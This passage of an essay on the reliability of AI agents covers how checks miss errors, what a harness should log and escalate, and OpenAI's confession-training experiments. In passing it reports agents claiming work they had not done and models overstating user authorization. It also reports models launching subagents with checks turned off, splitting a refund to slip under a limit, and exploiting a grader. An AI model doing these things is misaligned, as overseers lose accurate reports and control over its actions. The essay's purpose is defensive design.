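A check can miss a large share of errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 confirmed security failures in the work of coding agents as omission, inadequacy or introduction. The collection contains only failures, so it shows what kinds of error get through but not how often.

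A better check helps more than a lower retry limit. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed mechanical parts with CAD software. When an agent could declare a part finished without seeing measurements of its final shape, 22 of 120 otherwise valid parts were wrong without any warning. In two setups where the agent had to see measurements first, 5 of 126 and 4 of 89 were wrong in this way. If a better check in the example above cut undetectable errors from 10 to 2.5 percent per attempt by making the rest visible, unlimited retries would give 96 percent correct results and 4 percent hidden errors. The parts in the paper were common ones that the models had probably seen in training, so errors may be more frequent in unfamiliar designs.

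Reinforcement learning repeats the same selection on a larger scale. If training rewards every attempt that passes the check, one in seven rewarded attempts in the first example is a hidden error, as is every rewarded attempt on an impossible task. Using a check as the reward can therefore train bad habits into a model, even if the check is good enough for a single run.

### What to record and whom to tell

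The harness should write the log, because it runs every tool call and doesn't depend on the agent's account. Armstrong's permanent error log served the same purpose in Erlang systems. The agent should not have permission to change the log. The harness should also record its own faults and mark any answer it filled in itself, since the script in the Magentic-One runs printed final answers that no agent had produced.

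Not every entry needs a reader. The shop could use a different rule for each kind of recovery.

| Recovery | In the log | In the final report | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retried transient fault | Every attempt | One total for the run | If the total is unusually high |
| Different result or method | What the agent tried first, what it used instead, and why | A note beside each affected result | Before an irreversible action |
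| Denied permission | The denial and all later calls | Always | Before the agent tries another route |

Under these rules, the 100 retries take up one line of the report and the denied $180 refund gets its own.

A disclosure rule that relies only on the agent's honesty would be weak, because agents in Advani's data often claimed work they had not done. The harness can enforce part of the rule, for instance by requiring each refund decision to name the source of the delivery date. If the agent writes "carrier record" but the log contains no successful call to the carrier for that order, the harness rejects the decision. This check catches an undisclosed estimate, but not an agent that has the right date and misreads the policy.

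The harness should count retries per order, not per identical call, because agents nearly always change something when they repeat a call. The count also has to continue across restarts and subagents. The harness can then attach the number of attempts to each result. With the numbers above, the shop might send a reviewer every result that passed on the fourth attempt or later. If the harness allowed ten attempts, that would be only about six orders in 100, and about two thirds of those results would be wrong.

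Permission denials are harder to handle. The log contains two $90 refunds, each within the limit, so neither call looks wrong on its own. The harness should therefore apply the limit to the total refunded for each dispute. The cases Anthropic found suggest two more safeguards. The harness should keep its own record of approvals and check each call against it, since a model may overstate what a user authorized. It should also set every subagent's permissions and never let them exceed the parent's, because a model may start a subagent with the checks turned off.

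A coding agent may hit many harmless limits in a day, and a person who has to deal with every denial will soon stop reading them. Instead of escalating each one immediately, the harness can collect denials and let the agent continue with work that doesn't need the refused access. The only requirement is that the agent doesn't pursue the refused action by another route in the meantime.

### Training models to report their shortcuts

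No log records everything a model did in its reasoning, so developers have also tried to train models to admit their shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

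In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong. The first sentence was labeled 12 but had 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare a confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and still keep the reward for its bad behavior. This removes the penalty for disclosure that made concealment advantageous in the earlier example. But training continues to reward the bad behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it.

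One test supports the method. OpenAI trained a model with a grader it could fool, and used the same grader for answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to get a good score on the confession. The experiment was small, and OpenAI presents it as a proof of concept.

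Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. It would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 22 percent if it did so in a fifth of them.

Almost all the missed confessions happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions should therefore work best for deliberate substitutions and workarounds, where the model has the facts in its context. They should help least with truncated data, which led to fabrication most often in the experiments with broken tools, because an agent that believes its 200 orders are the complete list doesn't know it has anything to confess.

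For the refund run, the harness could ask the agent for a confession after each batch and compare it with the log. If the agent admits to an estimate or a split payment, the harness would report it to finance with the affected orders. If the log shows a denied refund that the confession doesn't mention, a person should examine the whole batch.
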